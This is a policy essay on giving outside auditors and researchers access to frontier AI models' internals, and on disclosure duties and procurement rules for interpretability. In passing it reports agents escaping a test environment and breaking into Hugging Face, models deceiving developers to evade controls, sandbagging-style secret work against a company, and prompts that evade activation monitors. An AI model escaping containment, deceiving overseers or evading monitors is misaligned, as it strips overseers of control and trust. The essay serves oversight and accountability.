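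The limit must apply to all outsiders together, because ten accomplices with separate allowances could copy the model in 81 days. A thief could also settle for a compressed copy with four bits per weight instead of 16, which would take one person about 200 days.

A limit this strict would also affect research. At 33 kilobytes per token for one layer, 1 GB holds the activations for about 30,000 tokens. Downloading the activations for a billion tokens at 1 GB a day would take about 90 years. A lie detector could work with much less data. Saving one averaged list of numbers for each of 3,000 replies would take about 100 MB. Larger studies would have to run where the model is hosted and send back only their results, an arrangement the National Deep Inference Fabric already provides for open models.

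A download limit does not stop rivals from imitating a model by training their own on its answers, and activations would give them more information per answer than text does. An access scheme would have to address that risk through vetting, contracts and a narrow set of permitted operations.

### Where the work is done

Requiring outsiders to work at the company's office gives the company the most control. They use its machines and leave with only their notes, if the company allows note-taking. This suits a short audit of secret documents much better than it suits a university researcher, whose project may take months and who may live on another continent.

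A remote interface is usually better for research. The company keeps the weights and runs approved operations on request, such as reading a layer or suppressing a feature. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access to no more than the project needs, and a record of what each user does.

A secure enclave is hardware that keeps data encrypted even from the machine's owner. It could in principle hide the model's weights from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the company. But all parties must be online at the same time, and the related tools are still too inefficient for routine use on very large calculations. For the most sensitive material, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests the simpler option of having a few members of the audit team read it on site, or having an AI system summarise it for them.

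### What auditors may demand under the law

The EU has the broadest power to access closed models. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92* describes how the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, or appoint independent experts to do so, to check that a company complies with the AI Act or to investigate systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand access to source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Evaluators may get every level of access that employees have.

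That is enough for any interpretability method. The regulation also lets the Commission make a company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. This stops the company from learning the tests, but it conflicts with a download limit, which only works if someone tracks what the evaluators download. The Commission could resolve this by letting the company record how much data is downloaded but not the queries.

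Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether they have had a contract with one over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but a strict reading would leave few candidates outside universities, because many of the people who know how to audit a frontier model learned by working with the companies. A company may object to an expert if it gives reasons, but the Commission decides. The experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the Commission can use the power only for enforcement and risk investigations, not for general research.

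Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have a more routine duty to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code does not define exactly. It accepts "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. If they are right, a company could satisfy the code without showing evaluators its model's internals. They suggest reserving white-box access for models with a large jump in abilities, or for when a release decision depends on the result.

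In the US, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced a bill with stronger audit duties, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. It went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two kinds of audit:

- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor annually to check whether it follows its own safety framework.
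- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also hire a verifier with a government licence. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate and report at least every six months.

Both would have a right to the records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for their work. A company that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the access clauses don't mention weights or activations, so a company might argue that a verifier needs only test results.

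To obtain a licence, a verifier must submit a plan of its methods. If the Commerce Department approved a plan that included interpretability, the company would struggle to argue that the verifier didn't need access to the internals. Congress could settle the matter more simply by adding the words "including weights, activations and gradients".

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) asks for less. Evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and system cards, use the developer's most capable models and ask the developer questions, but they would have no stated right to examine internals. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with similar material for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026): five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Such material can expose weak reasoning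 by the company, but it doesn't let an outsider test what the model is doing.

Time can be as important as access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records that the UK AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch, and that METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Sparse autoencoders and activation-to-text tools need training for each new model, so an auditor with a week would spend most of it preparing the tools. A good rule would therefore require companies to lend auditors any interpretability tools they have already built for the model, and give auditors time to check that the tools work.

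### The promise of employee-level access

In 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the team could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report.

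That September, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, Outlook India reported. These "embedded evaluators" would work inside the companies, where they could watch models during training and check whether staff followed safety procedures.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six METR employees who have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

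METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture is a serious obstacle to interpretability, because the length of an activation vector reveals the model's width, and anyone tracing a circuit needs to know which layer comes next. Anthropic could provide tools that hide these details, but METR would then have to trust the tools.

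OpenAI's agreements of November 16 with four assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) are narrower. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against it. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, and may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

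Safety researchers were disappointed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

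The missing messages matter most to someone checking the company's conduct. For interpretability research, the training data and unfinished models that OpenAI has agreed to share are more useful. But Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which is why its job looks like contract work to Mowshowitz. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns, so other researchers may still benefit.

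Companies that give less access than they promised are not necessarily acting in bad faith. They have trade secrets, and Mowshowitz thinks protecting them has made full access expensive and annoying to provide. A law would not remove that expense, but it would stop each company from deciding alone how much of its promise to keep.

### Publication, payment and disputes

Information that a company treats as a trade secret may also be evidence that its model is dangerous. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, weeks after publicly supporting editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. Days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had become more open.

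| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who controls the published report | Who rules on a disputed redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers | The company, from a licensed pool | The company publishes a redacted copy | A Commerce Department official |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | The company, or an agency by random assignment | The evaluator, except for confidential information | Nobody named, but the evaluator reviews the redactions |
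| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Nobody, though METR may object publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Apollo, subject to redactions | Nobody, though Apollo may explain their effect |

Of these arrangements, only the FRONTIER Act provides a neutral official to judge disputed redactions. The official would have 30 days for each review and could read the original text. However, only federal and state officials could start a review, so a verifier who thought the company had hidden an important finding would need to persuade one of them to do so.

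Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo is allowed to say so. This restriction protects the company from rumours, but a valuable tip may never reach the public.

Interpretability reports need a more specific rule on redactions. An account of a circuit might reveal how many layers a model has, which a company could reasonably want to hide. The rule should let the company remove the number but not the finding or the method, because other researchers need both to repeat the work on a different model.

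Companies usually pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic funds Faculty's work and already had a joint business group with Accenture, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

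The FRONTIER Act would forbid companies to tie an annual auditor's pay to the result, but a company could still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. Anthropic's framework offers a better remedy, in which developers would pay into a common fund and an agency would rate the evaluators and could assign the best ones at random. But a new agency might be no better than the companies at judging who is competent.

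### Access for researchers

None of this gives a university laboratory the right to study a closed model. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026) covers nine sections and does not mention access for independent researchers. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency and outside audits for catastrophic AI risks, which might prevent a state from granting researchers access itself.

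The closest precedent is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms. It lets approved researchers request private data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must publish their results for free.

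A national regulator approves the researchers. It also sets the technical and legal terms on which the platform hands over data, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*. A platform can object that a request threatens its security or trade secrets, but it has to propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator then decides.

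Access has mostly been delayed so far. RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026) reports that researchers could first apply on October 29, 2025. That was about three years after the law's adoption. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators were meeting the platforms almost seven months later to help launch the first requests. Researchers who sought public data under another part of Article 40 had already faced inconsistent forms and stalled requests. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing that kind of access.

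Three years is too long for AI, since a model may be obsolete before an application succeeds. A law on access to models should therefore contain the procedure and deadlines from the start. One version could work as follows:

1. A researcher at a university or nonprofit names the model, the question and the operations the experiment requires, and explains why an open model would not do. Ireland's regulator applies a similar test to platform data: Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells applicants to check first whether public data would meet their needs.
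2. The regulator checks the researcher's affiliation, funding and security, and decides within 30 days.
3. The company may object on security grounds, but must offer another way to answer the same question.
4. The researcher runs the experiment through a remote interface with a data limit.
5. The company has two weeks to request the removal of trade secrets. The regulator settles any dispute, and the researcher publishes.

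An access rule for interpretability research would require more of an AI company than Article 40 requires of a platform. A platform can copy a file and send it, but an AI company would have to keep a model running while outsiders experimented on it. Companies could easily afford the hardware, even for a model as large as Kimi K3, though supporting and supervising the users would cost extra. A government that wanted less resistance from companies could pay for the computing.

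Spying is a more serious objection. A foreign intelligence service would want a legal right to experiment on American models, and a university post is fairly easy to obtain as cover. The data limit would reduce what a spy could take, and regulators could at first restrict access to models that companies had replaced. These would often be no more capable than current open models, but researchers could still use them to check whether findings from open models hold for closed ones.

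### Legal protection for good-faith research

Researchers who study a closed model without a special agreement can lose their accounts or face a lawsuit, because companies' terms often forbid reverse engineering and defeating safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers or suspend their accounts. Carlini and colleagues sought OpenAI's permission before extracting the final layers of its models. Without a safe harbour, a company could refuse such a request only because the result might embarrass it.

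American law gives researchers partial protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law. The policy does not stop a company from suing, and a study of bias or deception may not count as security research. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research on AI trustworthiness, partly because the obstacles came from companies' terms of service and account bans, which an exemption would not change.

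The EU's code of practice goes further. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who test a model and publish their findings, as long as the evaluators don't misuse personal data or endanger the public and they follow the company's disclosure procedure. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, but it gives independent researchers no comparable protection.

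A safe harbour that is too broad could protect criminals who call themselves researchers, or leave victims of careless testing without compensation. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protecting only people who follow established good practice. A statute could require researchers to report dangerous flaws privately before making them public, take no more data than they need and leave other users' accounts alone.

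This protection would do less for interpretability than a right of access, because it would not open a closed model's internals. It would help people who learn about internals through public interfaces, and people who are given permission to look inside and then publish something the company dislikes. It would cost the government very little, and legislators could adopt it before deciding how secure interfaces should work or who should pay for them.

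## Disclosure duties

A disclosure duty requires a company to publish information about its work but leaves it free to decide what work to do. For interpretability, a developer would have to report how it inspected a model's internals before release. A developer that had done no inspection could comply by saying so. Outsiders would not need access to the model, so the risks of theft and of exposing trade secrets are smaller than under access rules. Amodei asked for this light rule in 2025.

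### How publishing could speed up research

Companies that publish their methods save their rivals time. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind described probes that read Gemini's activations for signs that a user is preparing a cyberattack. Existing designs worked on short prompts but often failed on long ones, so the team developed new ones that handled both. Another company building the same kind of monitor can skip the designs that often fail on long prompts.

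No law required Google DeepMind to publish this, and companies often have reasons not to. Suppose six companies each plan to spend $2 million testing a method that a seventh has already found useless. The seventh could save them $12 million by publishing a $50,000 report, but it would receive none of the savings and might prefer that its rivals waste the money. If every company had to report its failures, each would give up a little secrecy in exchange for the results of all the others.

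Publication also lets outsiders compare companies. A researcher with two job offers could see which employer had delayed a release because of an interpretability finding, and a hospital could see which supplier had studied its model's internals. Amodei hoped this would start a "race to the top". It would work only if readers cared about the disclosures and could judge them, and few hospital managers can tell whether a company has used sparse autoencoders well.

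Rival researchers need detailed technical documents, while customers and recruits need separate ones in which every company gives short answers to the same questions. Existing laws provide little of either on interpretability.

### What the American state laws require

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It places most duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they approach ten topics, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, weight security and incident response. The law does not mention interpretability.

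Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Much of it is basic information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their framework. A system card that contains all this satisfies the requirement. A company that relied on interpretability in a risk assessment would probably mention it, but one that used none would not have to say so.

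Under California's SB 53, some of the information most useful to researchers would never reach them. Developers must tell the state within 15 days if a model deceives them to get around their controls, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. SB 53 exempts both the incident reports and these summaries from public records requests. California will publish an annual summary of incidents from 2027, but only with anonymized, aggregated information.

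The bill was never meant to dictate methods. In its analysis of an early draft, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that developers would only have to say "whether and how" they managed catastrophic risk. The committee later reported that legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns.

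New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed the amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the same ten topics as California's law and also omits interpretability. Its stricter terms require developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic and to report incidents within 72 hours, and they allow penalties of up to $3 million for a repeat violation, compared with a limit of $1 million per violation in California.

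New York could also add interpretability to its disclosure requirements without passing another law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules, and may consider further publication requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". The act's examples concern incidents and safety frameworks, but the list is explicitly not exhaustive. Large developers pay the office's costs, so the state would not need new funding to read the reports.

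Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, requires an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois Senate passed a version of SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that repeats the ten topics and does not mention interpretability. The bill requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare companies. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has complied. The auditor would therefore have to check that a developer had examined activations before every release only if the developer's framework promised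 to do so.

Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws a de facto national standard because developers offer the same models nationwide. So one state could obtain interpretability disclosures that everyone can read. All three laws also require large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. If NIST published an interpretability standard, these developers would have to address it without any change to the laws.

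### The European code and Anthropic's proposal

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and companies can follow its voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may choose other ways to show this, and that the European Commission could begin enforcing the rules in August 2026.

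The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits all signatories to keep model documentation up to date. The documentation is mainly a technical description of the model, its training and its intended uses, for regulators and businesses that build on the model. The chapter does not require signatories to explain how the model reaches its answers.

Under the safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models must also send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before they put a model on the market, detailing how they identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. The code does not require them to use interpretability, but it says that evaluation teams should have activations and gradients where appropriate. A company that based a safety claim on interpretability work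 would need to describe that work.

The Model Report is probably the fullest account of internal inspection that any current rule would produce, but rivals and customers don't receive it. Companies publish only a summary, and only where the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risks. The European system can therefore inform a regulator while doing little to spread interpretability methods. To spread these methods, the AI Office could publish an annual digest of those in the reports, without naming companies.

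Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover more models than the American laws, since its computing threshold of 10²⁵ calculations is a tenth of theirs. Developers would publish a safety framework, system cards and, at least every six months, a risk report. Readers of the report should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has all the company's information.

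This is a demanding standard, but the framework never mentions interpretability, despite Amodei's request in 2025. Anthropic may have thought a separate item unnecessary because the requirement to summarise "testing methodologies and results" would cover any interpretability work a company had done. However, that requirement would not reveal which companies had done none.

Anthropic has also become less confident in disclosure as a policy. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the state laws but says that transparency alone is no longer sufficient because models are improving so quickly. This supports adding stronger rules alongside disclosure, but doesn't weaken the case for disclosure as a way to spread research.

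| Rule | What the public can read | What only officials receive | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework and a report on each model | Incident reports and summaries of internal risks | Not mentioned |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same | Not mentioned, but officials could add it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus a redacted audit | The same | Not mentioned |
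| EU code of practice | Summaries, where needed | Full Model Report and documentation | Not required |
| Anthropic's framework | Safety framework, system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews | Incident reports and annual certification | Not mentioned |

### What companies publish without being told to

Anthropic publishes the most about the internal workings of its own commercial models. Its reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview gave rates of unspoken test awareness and described features active during bad behaviour. Few other companies publish anything comparable.

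OpenAI has the skills to do interpretability research. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, mostly from OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder to find features in GPT-4o that helped explain why training the model on bad advice in one subject made it behave badly in others. Two months later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported deception rates based on a monitor that read the model's written reasoning. The monitor flagged 2.1% of responses, compared with 4.8% for the earlier model o3. This measurement was useful, but a monitor of this kind cannot detect anything the model doesn't write down.

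Google DeepMind has mostly published its interpretability work as research papers and as tools for its open Gemma models, with the Gemini probes as a partial exception. xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 reported tests of behaviour, including how often the model lied under pressure. An outsider reading these documents can't tell whether a company didn't inspect a given model's internals, inspected them and found nothing, or found something and left it out.

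The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best general measure of company openness, has the same gap. It is compiled mainly by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, and scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists all of them. They cover topics such as training data, energy use, risk evaluations and whistleblowers, but none concerns interpretability.

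| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The most recent edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from December 2025, scored 13 companies. IBM received 95, the highest score in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The average score fell partly because the Index used stricter indicators and added secretive companies, but some companies did become less open. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

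The rise in 2024 is encouraging for anyone drafting a disclosure rule. That year the researchers began asking companies to fill in a standard report, and companies responded by publishing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. So companies can answer standard questions fairly easily, but many stop when they aren't required to.

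The scores also cast doubt on the race to the top. The five companies in the table all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and all ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues infer that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* similarly attributes the differences to each company's own priorities rather than to pressures on the whole industry. A duty to disclose might therefore bring the worst companies up to a minimum without making the best ones do more.

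### What older disclosure laws achieved

The US Toxics Release Inventory is the classic case of a law that works by publicity. Since the late 1980s, factories have had to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release each year, though the law behind the inventory did not limit those releases. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that companies whose figures appeared in the first published data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Konar and Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

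Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, but publicity did not cause all of the decline. Other environmental rules tightened over the same period, and factories that used less than a set amount of a chemical did not have to report it. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that this threshold could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. *Toxics Release Information* (Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova, 1998) found that chemical companies under pressure from investors reduced releases at their own sites but sent more waste elsewhere, with little effect on the total.

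Drinking water rules provide a clearer test of disclosure. From 1998, larger American water suppliers had to mail customers an annual report on contamination, while smaller ones could use less direct methods. Bennear and Olmstead's *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008) compared suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that mailing the reports cut violations of health and other standards by 30% to 44%.

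Investors and householders could act on these reports because a pound of benzene or a breach of a water standard means the same thing for every company. Interpretability has no such unit, so a developer that reports 30 million features doesn't necessarily understand its model better than one that reports 10,000. Until researchers agree on measures, a law can require comparable facts about what companies did, such as whether they examined the final version of a model, but not a comparable score for how well they understood it.

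Clinical trial reporting is a closer parallel to interpretability because it concerns research. Researchers used to publish successful trials and leave failed ones unpublished. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance, and the number of trials on the US government's register rose by 73% in about five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. The journals had no legal power, but researchers wanted to publish in them.

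Registration seems to have made researchers report results more honestly. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large US government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit (57%). Of 25 published later, after researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance, two did (8%). Other changes in medicine may explain some of the difference, but researchers could no longer choose a flattering outcome afterwards.

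A 2007 US law required many clinical trials to post their results within a year of finishing. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that only 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. The government could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day, but it had never done so when the study appeared. Companies complied more often than universities, which suggests that organisations with compliance departments can meet such a duty if they take it seriously.

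### How disclosure can fail

The most predictable problem is boilerplate. *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) found that the median length of the annual reports American companies must file for investors roughly doubled between 1996 and 2013, to nearly 50,000 words, while the text became more repetitive and standardised. A company asked how it "approaches" interpretability could easily write that it invests in a range of state-of-the-art techniques and reviews them regularly, and rivals would learn nothing from that. Narrow questions with checkable answers are harder to evade.

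Redaction is harder to prevent, since companies have secrets worth protecting. The three state laws let developers remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must keep the original for five years and, where they can, describe each redaction and the reason for it. In California and New York, nobody outside the company routinely compares the redacted version with the original. The Illinois auditor may read the original, but state officials have a right only to a redacted copy of the audit. Anthropic has proposed that an evaluator publicly assess the redactions, which would be a useful addition to all three laws.

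Companies can also write a separate document for the regulator. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks developers should do. SB 53 fines a large developer that breaks "its own frontier AI framework". A developer with two documents can therefore make modest promises in the one the state enforces and ambitious ones in the voluntary one.

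Anthropic said it wanted its voluntary policy to be free to go beyond legal requirements or differ from them. This reasoning has some merit, because a company that faced a fine for missing any target would set easier targets. The law still partly covers the voluntary policy, since SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. But readers now have to compare two documents to learn which promises bind the company. A rule could require the company to mark the binding promises.

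A disclosure duty can lead a company to publish less. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. The Midas Project had a promise to hold OpenAI to only because OpenAI had published its framework. Lawyers at other developers could see from the dispute that vague promises are safer.

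Disclosure duties would penalise interpretability research if they applied only to developers that inspect their models. A developer that reads its model's activations may find evidence of deception, which it might then have to report to the state, explain in a system card and defend in court, while a developer that never looks has no such evidence to report. The remedy is to make every covered company answer the same questions, including those that did no inspection.

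### A sample clause

New York's office could adopt a rule like this, and other legislatures could add it to their existing reporting requirements. The rule's narrow questions are modeled on the pollution laws, and its advance registration is modeled on medicine.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it shall publish a statement that sets out:

1. **Methods:** the interpretability methods it used on the model, or the fact that it used none, and whether it trained the model on their results.
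2. **Coverage:** the versions and parts of the model it examined, and the kinds of input it used.
3. **Findings:** any result that bears on catastrophic risk, deception or awareness of being tested, and the experiments that could have shown the result to be wrong.
4. **Failures:** every analysis it had planned, including those it abandoned and those that found nothing.
5. **Effect on release:** whether any result changed, delayed or limited the release, and how.
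6. **Outside checks:** the tools, data or access that outsiders can use to test the findings, and the conditions.

The table shows the estimated cost of one statement, assuming a day of staff time costs $2,000. The number of days is illustrative and covers only writing and checking the statement, since the clause does not require research.

| Item | Staff time | Cost | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
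| Methods | 2 days | $4,000 | Which companies look inside their models, and which risk teaching a model to pass the inspection |
| Coverage | 3 days | $6,000 | Whether a company examined the model it sells or an earlier version |
| Findings | 15 days | $30,000 | Faults that other developers should look for |
| Failures | 8 days | $16,000 | Methods that rivals need not try again |
| Effect on release | 4 days | $8,000 | Whether the research influences decisions |
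| Outside checks | 8 days | $16,000 | How far readers have to take the company's word |
| Total | 40 days | $80,000 | |

A developer that released six models a year would spend $480,000, about 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company the state laws count as large. A developer with no interpretability work could complete the statement in an hour. This is deliberate, because it should not be expensive for a developer to admit that it has done no such work.

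Some answers could help attackers. If a company described exactly which direction in the activations its misuse monitor reads, attackers could look for prompts that evade the monitor. The published statement should name the method and its purpose, and leave the precise settings to a confidential annex. Under "Coverage", a company could keep its model's number of layers secret by saying that it looked halfway through the model, which would be nearly as useful to other researchers as the exact layer.

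Published statements will also end up in the training data of later models, which could learn from them how developers inspect models. Research papers already pose this risk. Developers can reduce it by filtering the statements out, and the state could help by publishing them with a standard marker that makes them easy to find.

The duty to disclose failures needs the most protection from selective reporting. Before the final round of testing, a developer could file a sealed list of its planned analyses with the state, which would open the list when the model is released. Interpretability researchers often discover things they were not looking for, so the developer should be free to add unplanned findings as long as it labels them. The duty would not cover exploratory experiments run mid-project, because the paperwork would soon slow down research.

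The clause would also need enforcement that doesn't punish candour. A state could fine a developer for omitting a planned analysis or misdescribing a result, but agree not to treat an honest report of a failed method as evidence of negligence. In Illinois, auditors could check the answers because they can already read a developer's internal records. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers, so the risk that an auditor would publicly contradict them might matter more to them than the fine.

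It's uncertain how much research the clause would prompt. It would probably get more information from companies that already do interpretability work and publish little of it, but nothing in the Index or the older laws suggests that a company would build a research team because it had to fill in a disclosure form. Officials could easily check the clause's effect in the third year by asking developers to name any method they had adopted or dropped because of another company's statement. If none could name one, the state should repeal the clause.

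## Government purchasing and technical standards

A large customer might persuade a company to start studying its models' internals, though disclosure rules probably won't. If a government agency prefers systems that people can understand, vendors can win sales by building them. No vendor has to take part, and agencies would have spent much of the money on AI anyway. But an agency must compare rival bids, and there is no accepted way to tell which of two AI systems is easier to understand.

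### Counting opacity as a cost

The Federation of American Scientists wants US agencies to prefer interpretable AI, especially for national security and other high-stakes work. In a memo, it suggests that agencies treat a poor understanding of a system's inner workings as a cost when they compare bids. It reasons that an opaque system's real cost is higher than its price because the system may have weaknesses that appear only after the agency depends on it.

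Suppose an agency receives two bids for software that sorts intelligence reports. An opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $10.8 million. For the comparison only, the agency adds 10% to the opaque bid, raising it to $11 million. The interpretable system wins, and the agency pays $10.8 million for it.

| Surcharge on the opaque bid | Surcharge on the other bid | Prices compared | Winner |
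|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | $10.5 million and $10.8 million | Opaque system |
| 8% | None | $10.8 million and $10.8 million | Tie |
| 10% | None | $11.0 million and $10.8 million | Interpretable system |
| 10% | 3% | $11.0 million and $11.1 million | Opaque system |

The last row matters because the memo assumes a "gradient of interpretability", on which even the better system would probably carry some surcharge.

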